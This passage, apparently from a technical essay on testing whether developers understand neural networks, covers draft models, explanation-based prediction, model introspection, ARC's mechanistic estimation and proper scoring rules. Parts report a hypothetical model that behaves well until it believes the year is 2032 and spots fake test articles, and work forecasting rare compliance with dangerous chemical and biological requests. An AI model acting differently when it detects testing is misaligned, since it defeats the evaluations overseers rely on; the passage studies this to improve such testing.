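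Sharma (2026), in *TVP*, compared ways of training draft models, mainly for the open-weight Qwen3 models. A draft model's performance depended heavily on how certain the target model was. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B with Sharma's best training method. Entropy measures how widely the target model spreads its probability across tokens. At 0.05 nats, one token has about 99% of the probability, while 1 to 2 nats is like an even split among roughly three to seven tokens.

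| Entropy of the target's prediction | Share of positions | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 nats | 47.6% | 87.6% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 nats | 10.9% | 63.6% |
| 1 to 2 nats | 13.0% | 47.4% |
| Above 3 nats | 0.1% | 25.7% |

These draft models read the target's own activations from its pass over the preceding text, an advantage that Turner would not allow. That pass already reveals the next token, so the table shows how well a low-compute model can guess the tokens after it.

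Developers can build a good draft model without understanding the target. Sharma further trained a released draft model for Qwen3-8B, using a loss designed to raise acceptance. The average number of tokens per check rose from 3.57 to 4.48, though some of the gain may have come from training text that was closer to the test conditions. Developers can likewise meet a stricter tolerance by training a surrogate more, which is a serious problem for the idea that such a tolerance forces them to understand their models.

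### Predicting with the help of an explanation

An examiner can try to separate understanding from other sources of accuracy by having the same forecaster predict twice, with and without an explanation of the network. Any improvement should then be due to the explanation.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used prediction to score explanations of single neurons. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes their procedure. GPT-4 was given five 64-token excerpts in which a neuron was especially active, with the neuron's activity at each token rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity on new text from the description alone. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activity.

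Correlation is a lenient standard because predictions of 1, 2 and 3 get a perfect score even if the real values are 10, 20 and 30. A predictor may also score well without relying much on the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) finds structural shortcuts in the data used for these tests, and includes a useful control in which the same predictor trains with the explanation left blank. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in such scores to how researchers set up the pipeline.

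Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, to write short descriptions of features in its own activations. Features are directions in the activations that tend to stand for one thing. A separate model then used each description to predict where the feature would be active. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.45, compared with 0.43 for labels from a public database and 0.34 for borrowing the label of the most similar known feature. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variance, so the predictions are far from exact even for a single feature of a fairly small model.

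Other tests use explanations to predict a model's answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates this idea, from Chen and colleagues, with an example. If a model says that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim, a reader will expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version with a control. The forecaster first sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the new answer. The forecaster then sees the model's explanation of its first answer and predicts again. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs both rounds with human forecasters as well as language models.

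The largest positive result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, where each question had two possible answers. For example, a pair might ask whether each of two patients has heart disease, where the patients differ in at most two details, such as age. Five other language models predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations from the tested models raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model wrote the explanations.

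Since a forecaster who is already right 90% of the time can't gain 20 points, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An increase from 70% to 79%, for example, is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The 18 models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% on this measure. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

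Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five forecasters to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving it into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) got a less encouraging result. Five forecasters, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, made yes-or-no predictions about how two Qwen models would answer on changed versions of longer transcripts. The Qwen models' ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weak forecasters but hurt the strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific statements that were often wrong. The paper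 suggests that its results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. That seems plausible to me, since a record with a few listed features is much easier to explain than an open-ended conversation.

These forecasters all had an easier job than Turner's developers, because they knew the model's answer to a similar question and had to predict only a single yes or no. When the output is longer, even a good explanation doesn't determine the wording. For example, if a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can expect a summary of articles about the Paris Olympics to mention the opening ceremony, but can't predict the exact words.

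### Models that predict their own answers

A language model can also forecast its own output. Researchers describe a situation to the model, ask what it would say, and then put it in that situation. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Laine and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were fairly good at this. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and other models to predict that same behaviour, and the first model did better than the others. They concluded that a model has access to information about itself that its past behaviour doesn't reveal.

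Others doubt this. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that models needed special training before they showed much sign of introspection, and that one model may forecast better than another for many reasons. A model may also be good at predicting any model similar to it, and it is most similar to itself. In the same study, Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models' answers matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than other models' probabilities. That book calls the evidence on special self-access mixed.

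Li and colleagues found the same pattern as Binder when models explained activations. Llama-3.1-8B explained its own features better than Qwen3-8B explained them, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.41. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B matched it only after extra training to translate between the two models' activations, and still did worse on whole activations, at 0.34 against about 0.50. Explainers did better the more similar they were to the target, which fits the view that resemblance explains a good part of the effect.

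*Strangers to Themselves* finds no sign that models have special self-knowledge when they predict how often they will do something. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions about themselves reached a correlation of 0.24, no better than the 0.28 they reached when asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave. Asking models about themselves did lower their estimates of harmful behaviour. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions but also changed the behaviour it was predicting. Li and colleagues avoid that problem by training a copy and leaving the target unchanged.

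An examiner gains little by letting a model predict its own output. This saves computation only when the real output is long. When the prediction is right, the examiner learns something about the model but hardly anything about the developer.

### What limits exact prediction

Language models usually choose each token at random according to their probabilities, so even a forecaster who knew those probabilities exactly would sometimes predict the wrong token. In Turner's example, the likeliest token had a probability of 0.04, so such a forecaster would be right at most 4% of the time. The examiner can avoid this problem by asking for the probabilities, as Turner did, which requires a suitable way of scoring them, or by having the model always choose its likeliest token.

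Asking for the exact output on a given input doesn't guarantee one right answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input on different runs. Small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can cause this. An examiner who wants exact outputs should run each prompt several times and drop the prompts whose outputs disagree.

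Small differences matter most when the top two options are close. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, calculates how far a forecaster's probabilities can be from the network's before the two might disagree about the top token. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(*p*/*q*) over tokens drawn from *p*. If the network's top two probabilities are *p*₀ and *p*₁, the smallest divergence that can change the top token is

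*p*₀ log(2*p*₀/(*p*₀ + *p*₁)) + *p*₁ log(2*p*₁/(*p*₀ + *p*₁)).

The smallest divergence at which a forecaster can get the top token wrong is about 0.46 when the top two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 5%, but only about 0.00026 when they have 40% and 38%. Sharma also gives a simpler guarantee. If the divergence is at most ε and the gap between the top two probabilities is more than √(2ε), the forecaster has the right top token. A forecaster with a divergence of 0.02 on every prompt will therefore get the top token right wherever the gap is more than 20 percentage points, but could get it wrong where the gap is smaller.

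The same goes for the labels of an image classifier. A forecaster who estimates the classifier's probabilities closely can still predict the wrong label for an image near the boundary between two categories, while a rough estimate can be enough to get an easy image right. The examiner can record the gap between the top two probabilities for each input and count a miss on a near tie less than a miss on a clear case.

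Long outputs are even harder to predict, because each token depends on the ones before it. A forecaster who gets each token right 99% of the time, given that all earlier tokens were right, will predict a whole 100-token answer correctly about 37% of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. After a mistake, the forecaster's later predictions are based on text that differs from the model's output.

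Speculative decoding shows the effect in practice. Sharma's best draft model for Qwen3-8B had about 3.5 tokens accepted on average before the first rejection when it drafted seven tokens at a time, and only about 4.0 when it drafted 15. A constant 82.5% chance of acceptance per token would explain the first figure, but it would give nearly 4.5 accepted tokens in the longer drafts. The shortfall fits Sharma's observation that later positions are harder to predict. Speculative decoding still works because the target model corrects the text after each rejection and the draft model continues from there, but a forecaster who has to submit the whole answer in advance gets no corrections.

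Turner's test avoids the problem by covering only the next token after each prompt. Developers could therefore pass without knowing how a long answer would turn out. Turner recognised that a company might understand important parts of a model yet not realise that it becomes dangerous as it generates more text. He thought this fairly unlikely, but wanted to rule it out.

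## Asking for accuracy and other averages

Asking for an average avoids much of the difficulty of predicting exact outputs. Near ties and random token choices matter little over thousands of inputs, because the errors they cause tend to cancel out. But running the network on a small sample of inputs is also a good way to estimate an average. To beat sampling under the same compute cap, a forecaster has to get information from the weights that isn't available from a handful of outputs.

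### Deducing a probability from its parts

In *Competing with sampling*, ARC imagines a program that checks a model's outputs and flags the catastrophic ones. Someone studying the checker finds that it flags an output only when three conditions all hold. They also find that the conditions are independent, meaning that when one holds, the others are no more or less likely to hold. If each condition holds for one input in a million, all three hold for

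10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

of inputs. Sampling would take about 10^18 forward passes to find a single case. ARC puts the cost of estimating the three separate probabilities at roughly three million samples. This is a little optimistic, since a million samples will contain no case of a one-in-a-million condition 37% of the time, but even a hundred times as many samples would be a tiny fraction of 10^18.

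The answer depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If the same inputs trigger all three, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC gives a small example of this mistake. Each of three bits is 1 half the time, and a circuit outputs 1 if both pairs, (*x*₁, *x*₂) and (*x*₂, *x*₃), are all 1s. Multiplying the probabilities for the two pairs gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But the pairs share *x*₂, so the circuit outputs 1 whenever all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8.

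ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from reasoning about how the network works, without assuming that unseen inputs behave like seen ones. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) contrasts this with sampling, using the average of a score over the whole numbers up to 2^30. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose a forecaster checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. A sampler would estimate the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic forecaster starts by presuming that the two kinds of number are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The unchecked numbers are then expected to add zero to the total, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

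The mechanistic forecaster can check numbers chosen at random, as long as they don't treat those numbers as typical of the rest. This restriction can make the estimate much worse than sampling. In another of ARC's examples, a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs the forecaster tries. If there are 2^*n* possible inputs, the mechanistic estimate is 100/2^*n*, while a sampler would estimate 1. If the network always outputs 1, the sampler is right, and the mechanistic forecaster stays wrong until someone explains why the network always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimate can also be very crude, as when ARC's *AlgZoo* estimates 10% accuracy for a model that chooses between ten numbers.

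### Passing averages through the layers

ARC's main mechanistic method for neural networks is cumulant propagation, which it introduced in 2022. The forecaster describes the input distribution with a few statistics, then calculates how each layer changes those statistics.

A single neuron is simple enough to work out by hand. Let its input *z* follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, use a known formula for the mean output when the input has mean μ and standard deviation σ:

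σφ(μ/σ) + μΦ(μ/σ).

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the second term disappears and the mean is φ(0) = 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The average squared output is 0.5, because negative inputs contribute nothing, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.399², or about 0.341. Estimating the same mean from 100 sampled passes would give a standard error of about 0.058.

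A neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of many such outputs. The mean of the sum is the weighted sum of the means. Its variance depends on the neurons' variances and covariances, which measure how much pairs of neurons rise and fall together. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, show the effect of ignoring covariances. Suppose 100 neurons all copy the same input, which has variance 1, and the next neuron averages them. The average also has variance 1, but a forecaster who treats the 100 neurons as independent would calculate a variance of 1/100.

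The mean output of the next ReLU is harder to compute because it depends on the whole shape of the incoming distribution. The usual shortcut is to assume that this distribution is normal too. Suppose the next neuron subtracts the output of one of the ReLU neurons above from that of another with an independent input, then applies ReLU. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.682, so the shortcut gives a mean output of about 0.329, while the exact answer is 0.282. The shortcut is inaccurate because the difference isn't normal. Both neurons output zero a quarter of the time, which makes the difference exactly zero.

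Kuang and Lin give a case where the shortcut fails more seriously. A neuron outputs 0 or 2 equally often, so its mean and variance are both 1. The next neuron fires only if it receives more than 3, so it never fires. But a normal distribution with the same mean and variance exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time, so a forecaster using the shortcut would predict that the second neuron sometimes fires.

The shortcut gets better as layers get wider, because the sum of many weakly related numbers tends towards a normal distribution. A forecaster can also use higher cumulants to track how far each distribution is from normal. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All cumulants of third order or above are zero for a normal distribution, so nonzero ones measure a departure from it.

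The forecaster chooses a highest order *K* and then works forward:

1. For independent standard normal inputs, set every variance to 1 and every other cumulant to zero.
2. At each set of weights, combine the previous layer's cumulants according to the weights. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the function with a polynomial suited to the estimated mean and variance, and calculate the new cumulants from it. This step is approximate because the forecaster drops most cumulants above order *K*.
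4. At the last layer, take the first-order cumulant as the estimate of the mean output.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges mechanistic estimates against sampling with the same amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it has a suitable explanation of the network.

Let *M*_θ be a network with architecture *M* and weights θ, whose input has two parts, *c* and *x*. Let π be an explanation of the network and *G*_M an estimator, that is, an algorithm that uses the explanation to estimate the network's average output. Finally, ε is a tolerance, with smaller values demanding more accuracy and allowing more time. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every choice of weights has an explanation at most about as long as the weights, such that for every ε:

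- *G*_M runs in time O(Time(*M*_θ)/ε²), meaning at most a constant multiple of the time for 1/ε² forward passes.
- Its error satisfies E_c[(*G*_M(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]].
- *G*_M is mechanistic.

E_c and E_x are averages over random choices of *c* and *x*, and Var_x is the variance over *x*. The right-hand side of the second condition is the mean squared error of sampling with 1/ε² passes, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to the 100-pass cap in the running example.

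The principle is unproven, and it can't be proved as stated because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. ARC says that in practice its researchers have firm opinions about what counts as mechanistic. The requirement that a method be mechanistic can't simply be dropped, because sampling itself meets the other two conditions.

The context *c* is drawn at random after π is complete, so that π can't simply state the answer. The more of the input *c* fixes, the narrower the average becomes, and if *c* is the entire input, the question is instance-level. The variance over *x* is then zero, so the estimate must be exact. One forward pass gives the exact answer, and it counts as mechanistic because it assumes nothing about other inputs. The principle is therefore trivial for single inputs, and it doesn't help with the instance-level tests that Turner and Chan had in mind, where the forecaster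 isn't allowed even one forward pass per question.

ARC defends the principle by arguing that surprising averages must have causes. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple analysis suggests an average of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that a sampler could detect with about 10,000 samples. If the outputs for all 2^100 inputs were like separate coin flips, a gap this large would be practically impossible. The cause may be that parts of the circuit share inputs, as in the example with *x*₂, and an explanation can include this fact. Or it may be that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then needs to include only the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can check the 1,024 combinations itself. With time to check only 512 of them, it would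 do only slightly better than sampling, so ARC claims only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. It expects them to do far better on trained networks, which have more structure.

This bold conjecture implies, as Wu and colleagues point out, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies. A good explanation may also exist without anyone being able to find it. The ARC researcher notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training. A developer with training records might then predict averages that an outside auditor with only the final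 weights could not.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that good explanations very likely exist for everything a network does. But he gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

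### Wide random networks

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on untrained networks. Each layer has *n* neurons, and the weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/*n*, a standard starting point for training. The task is to estimate the mean of each output over standard normal inputs. The estimator receives each network's weights and has to estimate the means for that particular network, not just for a typical random one.

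In theory and in experiments on wide networks, the mean squared error shrinks with the width at a rate that depends on the highest order the forecaster tracks:

| Highest order *K* | Statistics added at this order | Distinct values per layer at width 256 | Mean squared error falls like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Means, plus one number for the total variance | 256 means | 1/*n* |
| 2 | Variances and covariances | 32,896 | 1/*n*² |
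| 3 | Three-way joint statistics | 2.8 million | 1/*n*³ |
| 4 | Four-way joint statistics | 183 million | 1/*n*⁴ |

The calculation for *K* = 1 takes about as much compute as two forward passes. For *K* = 2 at width 256, it takes as much as several hundred passes, because the forecaster has to multiply matrices by each other, while a forward pass multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers. Only the *K* = 1 calculation would fit under a cap of 100 passes.

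An earlier form of the method did not achieve these error rates. The covariance between two neurons in a wide random network is typically small, about 1/√*n*, so approximating it adds little error. A neuron's own variance does not shrink with width, so the same approximation leaves an error that widening the network doesn't remove. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances separately and, when *K* is odd, also keep one number summarising the next order. Without these two changes, the method would not be competitive with sampling.

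Their main theorem concerns networks with a fixed number of layers. To reach a mean squared error of order ε² on a network of width *n*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε². The algorithm saves this factor of *n* by storing the largest set of cumulants in compressed form. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and it requires a fairly tight tolerance, with ε² shrinking at least as fast as 1/*n*². It also gives no guarantee at any particular width.

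ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes experiments on ReLU networks, with compute measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. It reports that for networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best algorithms sometimes matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs.

Wu and colleagues did even better on rare events. They changed the final step so that an output counted only if it exceeded 3, which made the mean output a small probability. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes. Sampling with that budget is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% of the true value even at probabilities around one in 570,000. It beat every other method they tried until the probability was close to one in 57 million.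 Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

Depth is a serious limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows like (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. If so, doubling the number of layers would multiply the error by about eight when *K* = 3, while sampling error doesn't grow with depth. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks. On narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse.

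The units of the cap also matter. When Wu and colleagues measured running time in seconds, their algorithms still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers but often lost to it in deeper ones. Their code spent most of its running time on a small share of the operations, which it handled inefficiently. Better code should help, but for now a cap in seconds would favour sampling much more than a cap in FLOPs would.

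Some evidence also comes from other random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on tasks such as estimating how often a random assignment of true and false satisfies a random set of logical conditions. In 2026, ARC helped launch a public contest to improve ARC's estimates for random networks.

### Trained networks

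An examiner will nearly always ask about a trained network. Exact answers are possible if the network has a single hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, because a weighted sum of those inputs is also normal, whatever the weights are. Thompson and McCrory trained a network with 12 hidden neurons to estimate the health of lithium-ion batteries from two measurements, then calculated the mean and variance of its output. The typical gap between the calculated and sampled means fell from 0.0022 with 1,000 samples to 0.00007 with a million, as expected if the calculations are exact and only the sampling is noisy.

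Errors build up with more layers. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) looks at an earlier method that passes means and covariances through networks with uncertain weights. The earlier method's predictions were badly distorted after five layers, and it was competitive only on networks with one or two layers. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) studied trained networks in a similar way. Wu and colleagues note that Fischer and colleagues could even train small models for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, using separate input statistics for each class. But the 2022 implementation went no further than covariances.

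Cumulant propagation works on random networks partly because the higher-order cumulants are small, but training can make particular ones large. ARC hopes to give the estimator advice, possibly updated at every training step, about which ones to track. It reported partial progress in *Competing with sampling* on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. The ARC researcher says in the 2026 overview that ARC still doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use this kind of structure, and that continued failure would be a bad sign.

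ARC's earlier experiments on language models had mixed results. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on models with one to four layers and roughly a million weights. Each method could use about 100,000 forward passes to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. The researchers ran a billion samples to find the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best method that used the model's internals split the final activations into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and recombined them to imitate many more samples than it had run. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. It also made little use of the earlier layers and still needed samples, so it was only partly mechanistic.

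Nothing comparable exists for the largest models. Christiano's example is the rate at which GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems. People can measure this rate by running the model, but they can't predict it by analysing how the model works.

Real inputs are a further obstacle because they don't follow a simple formula. Studying a chatbot's weights won't reveal how often people ask it for homework help. The ARC researcher proposes learning about the inputs from samples but keeping the analysis of the network mechanistic. Training has shaped the weights to look good to people, and possibly even to fool them, but nothing has shaped the inputs that way. In a simple case, the inputs are normally distributed with a known variance but an unknown mean. A forecaster can estimate the mean from sample inputs and use it to calculate the network's average output, which is more accurate than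 running the network on the same samples. An examiner who wants to allow this should give forecasters sample inputs even when the cap rules out running the network on them.

### Extrapolating to an average

Forecasters can also predict an average by induction, which means assuming that a pattern in known cases will continue. A common way is to fit a scaling curve to smaller models. Suppose a developer trains three models in the same way, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and their error rates are 40%, 20% and 10%. The obvious forecast for the next model in the series is 5%. This forecast takes no forward passes of that model, so even a cap of zero doesn't prevent it.

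A forecast from a scaling curve depends on the trend continuing and on the large model being trained and tested like the small ones. The curve also gives the same forecast for any two models with the same training compute, even if one has a hidden flaw. It is less useful for narrow classes of input, since performance on a few hundred unusual photographs may not follow a smooth trend.

Another approach extrapolates from common behaviour to rare behaviour in the same model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces some unwanted behaviour. A model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of complying, and over many queries at least one such failure can become likely. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour,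 the chance that at least one does is 63%.

Jones and colleagues want to predict the elicitation probability of the worst query after release, when there are far more queries than in any test. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest test scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high. If the distribution's tail has a common shape called a Gumbel tail, these points lie close to a straight line, which they can extend to larger numbers of queries.

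To simplify, suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 10^−6 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast probability is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

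In one set of tests, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries about making dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, which is much quicker than generating full answers but only roughly indicates whether the model gives useful instructions.

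The method assumes a particular shape for the tail and that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. It relies on just ten scores, so a few odd queries can change the forecast considerably. A factor of ten is a wide margin for an examiner judging whether a developer understands a model, though it may be enough to warn the developer of a problem before release.

In rare-event tests on random networks, Wu and colleagues compared cumulant propagation with other methods, including one that estimated the first three orders of cumulants from samples just before the final step and extrapolated from those. This extrapolation beat plain sampling, but propagating the cumulants from the start was more accurate. On Hilton's small trained models, however, a method based on sampling did best.

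Hilton also describes a case in which extrapolation from test queries would fail. A model behaves well until it believes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. If it recognises that every newspaper article testers show it is fake, none of their queries will have a raised elicitation probability, so there will be no trend to extrapolate. Hilton suggests randomising details that might reveal that an article is fake, such as the president's name, so that a tiny fraction of the possible articles would convince the model. A mechanistic estimator could then use the weights to estimate the probability of the bad behaviour, without anyone finding one of those articles.

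## Proper scoring rules for both kinds of prediction

A forecaster who has studied a network is usually still unsure about it, and may think that a particular label is probably correct or that accuracy on night photographs is near 80%. The examiner must score such beliefs, and the choice of formula affects what the forecaster will report. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes this problem at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters were tempted into "playing the system" because it was often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect their scores than to work out the weather.

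Suppose a forecaster states a probability that a label is correct, and the penalty is the distance between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if not. This rule rewards forecasters for claiming a certainty they don't have. A forecaster who believes the probability is 90% and says so has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, but saying 100% instead lowers it to 0.10.

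A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The standard reference, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), traces the idea back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

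Brier's rule charges the square of the distance instead. Let *p* be the forecaster's true probability that the label is correct and *q* the probability they report. They pay (1 − *q*)² if the label is correct and *q*² if it isn't, so their expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report. The second is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 90% expects a loss of 0.09 if they report 90% and 0.10 if they report 100%.

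Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the score when there are two outcomes. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would do best to say 30% every time, which would score 0.42, while saying 20% every time would score 0.44. The actual forecasts scored 0.19.

Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that every proper rule for a finite set of outcomes corresponds to a convex curve, one that never bends downward, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version. The curve plots an honest forecaster's expected reward, where reward is the negative of the loss, against their belief *p*. Reporting *q* amounts to choosing the straight line that touches the curve at *q*, and the forecaster's expected reward is the height of that line at *p*. Such a line never rises above a convex curve, so no report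 has a higher expected reward than *p*. Any convex curve gives a proper rule in this way, so examiners have many rules to choose from. The rules differ mainly in where the curve bends most.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the first general result of this kind to McCarthy in 1956, and describes how proper rules spread through meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s. People learn to exploit improper rules. In a laboratory experiment with an improper rule, Nelson and Bessler (1989) found that subjects who forecast over many periods behaved strategically, as the theory predicts. Inexperienced subjects sometimes missed the best strategy at first, but a company with a licence at stake would probably learn faster.

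### Scoring next-token probabilities

The logarithmic score charges the forecaster −log *q*(*y*), where *q*(*y*) is the probability they gave to the outcome *y* that occurred. If the true probabilities are *p*(*y*), the expected loss is

−Σ *p*(*y*) log *q*(*y*) = *H*(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*).

*H*(*p*) is the entropy of the true distribution, which the forecaster can't change. KL(*p*‖*q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Sharma used to measure how far a forecaster's probabilities are from the network's. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so this rule is strictly proper too.

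In the earlier example, a language model gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 30% and "fish" 10%, and a forecaster predicts 50%, 30% and 20%. The entropy is 0.898 nats and the divergence is 0.040, so the forecaster's expected loss is 0.938. Nearly all of that loss comes from the model's random choice of token. A weather forecaster's score includes the same kind of randomness because nobody can look up the true probability of rain. But an examiner can read the model's probabilities from one forward pass and score the forecaster on the divergence alone. A perfect forecaster then scores zero on every prompt, even when the model's entropy is high.

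Turner's test measured the average error in predicted log-probabilities, which rewards a different answer than the divergence does when the forecaster is unsure. Suppose a developer thinks the model gives "achieved" a probability of either 1% or 9%, and considers both equally likely. The expected divergence is lowest if they report 5%, which is also their own probability that the next token will be "achieved". The expected squared error in the log-probability is lowest at 3%, and the expected absolute error is the same for every report from 1% to 9%. Testers who use log-probability errors should therefore tell forecasters which kind of error they will average.

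The logarithmic score suits rare behaviours much better than the Brier score does. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 replies and a forecaster predicts it will occur once in a million. The mistake raises their expected Brier loss by 0.1%, which no realistic test would detect, but raises their expected logarithmic loss by about 75%.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens has an infinite loss, which no later success can offset. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so a forecaster who lists only the likely ones has to leave some probability for the rest. The examiner can prevent accidental infinite losses by setting a minimum probability in advance.

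### Calibration and resolution

With a large batch of instance-level predictions, the examiner can find out where a Brier score comes from. Put together all the inputs that received the same stated probability. In group *k*, let *n*_k be the number of inputs, *q*_k the stated probability and *o*_k the share of labels that were correct. Let *N* be the total number of inputs and *o* the overall share correct. The average Brier loss is then

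(1/*N*) Σ *n*_k(*q*_k − *o*_k)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*_k(*o*_k − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

The first term, reliability, measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The second term, resolution, improves the score and is large when the forecaster's groups have very different outcomes. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the network and the test.

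In the running example, the uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Four forecasters might do as follows:

| What the forecaster says | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every input | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| 99% for easy inputs, 81% for hard ones | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0819 |
| 100% for easy inputs, 70% for hard ones | 0.0061 | 0.0081 | 0.0880 |
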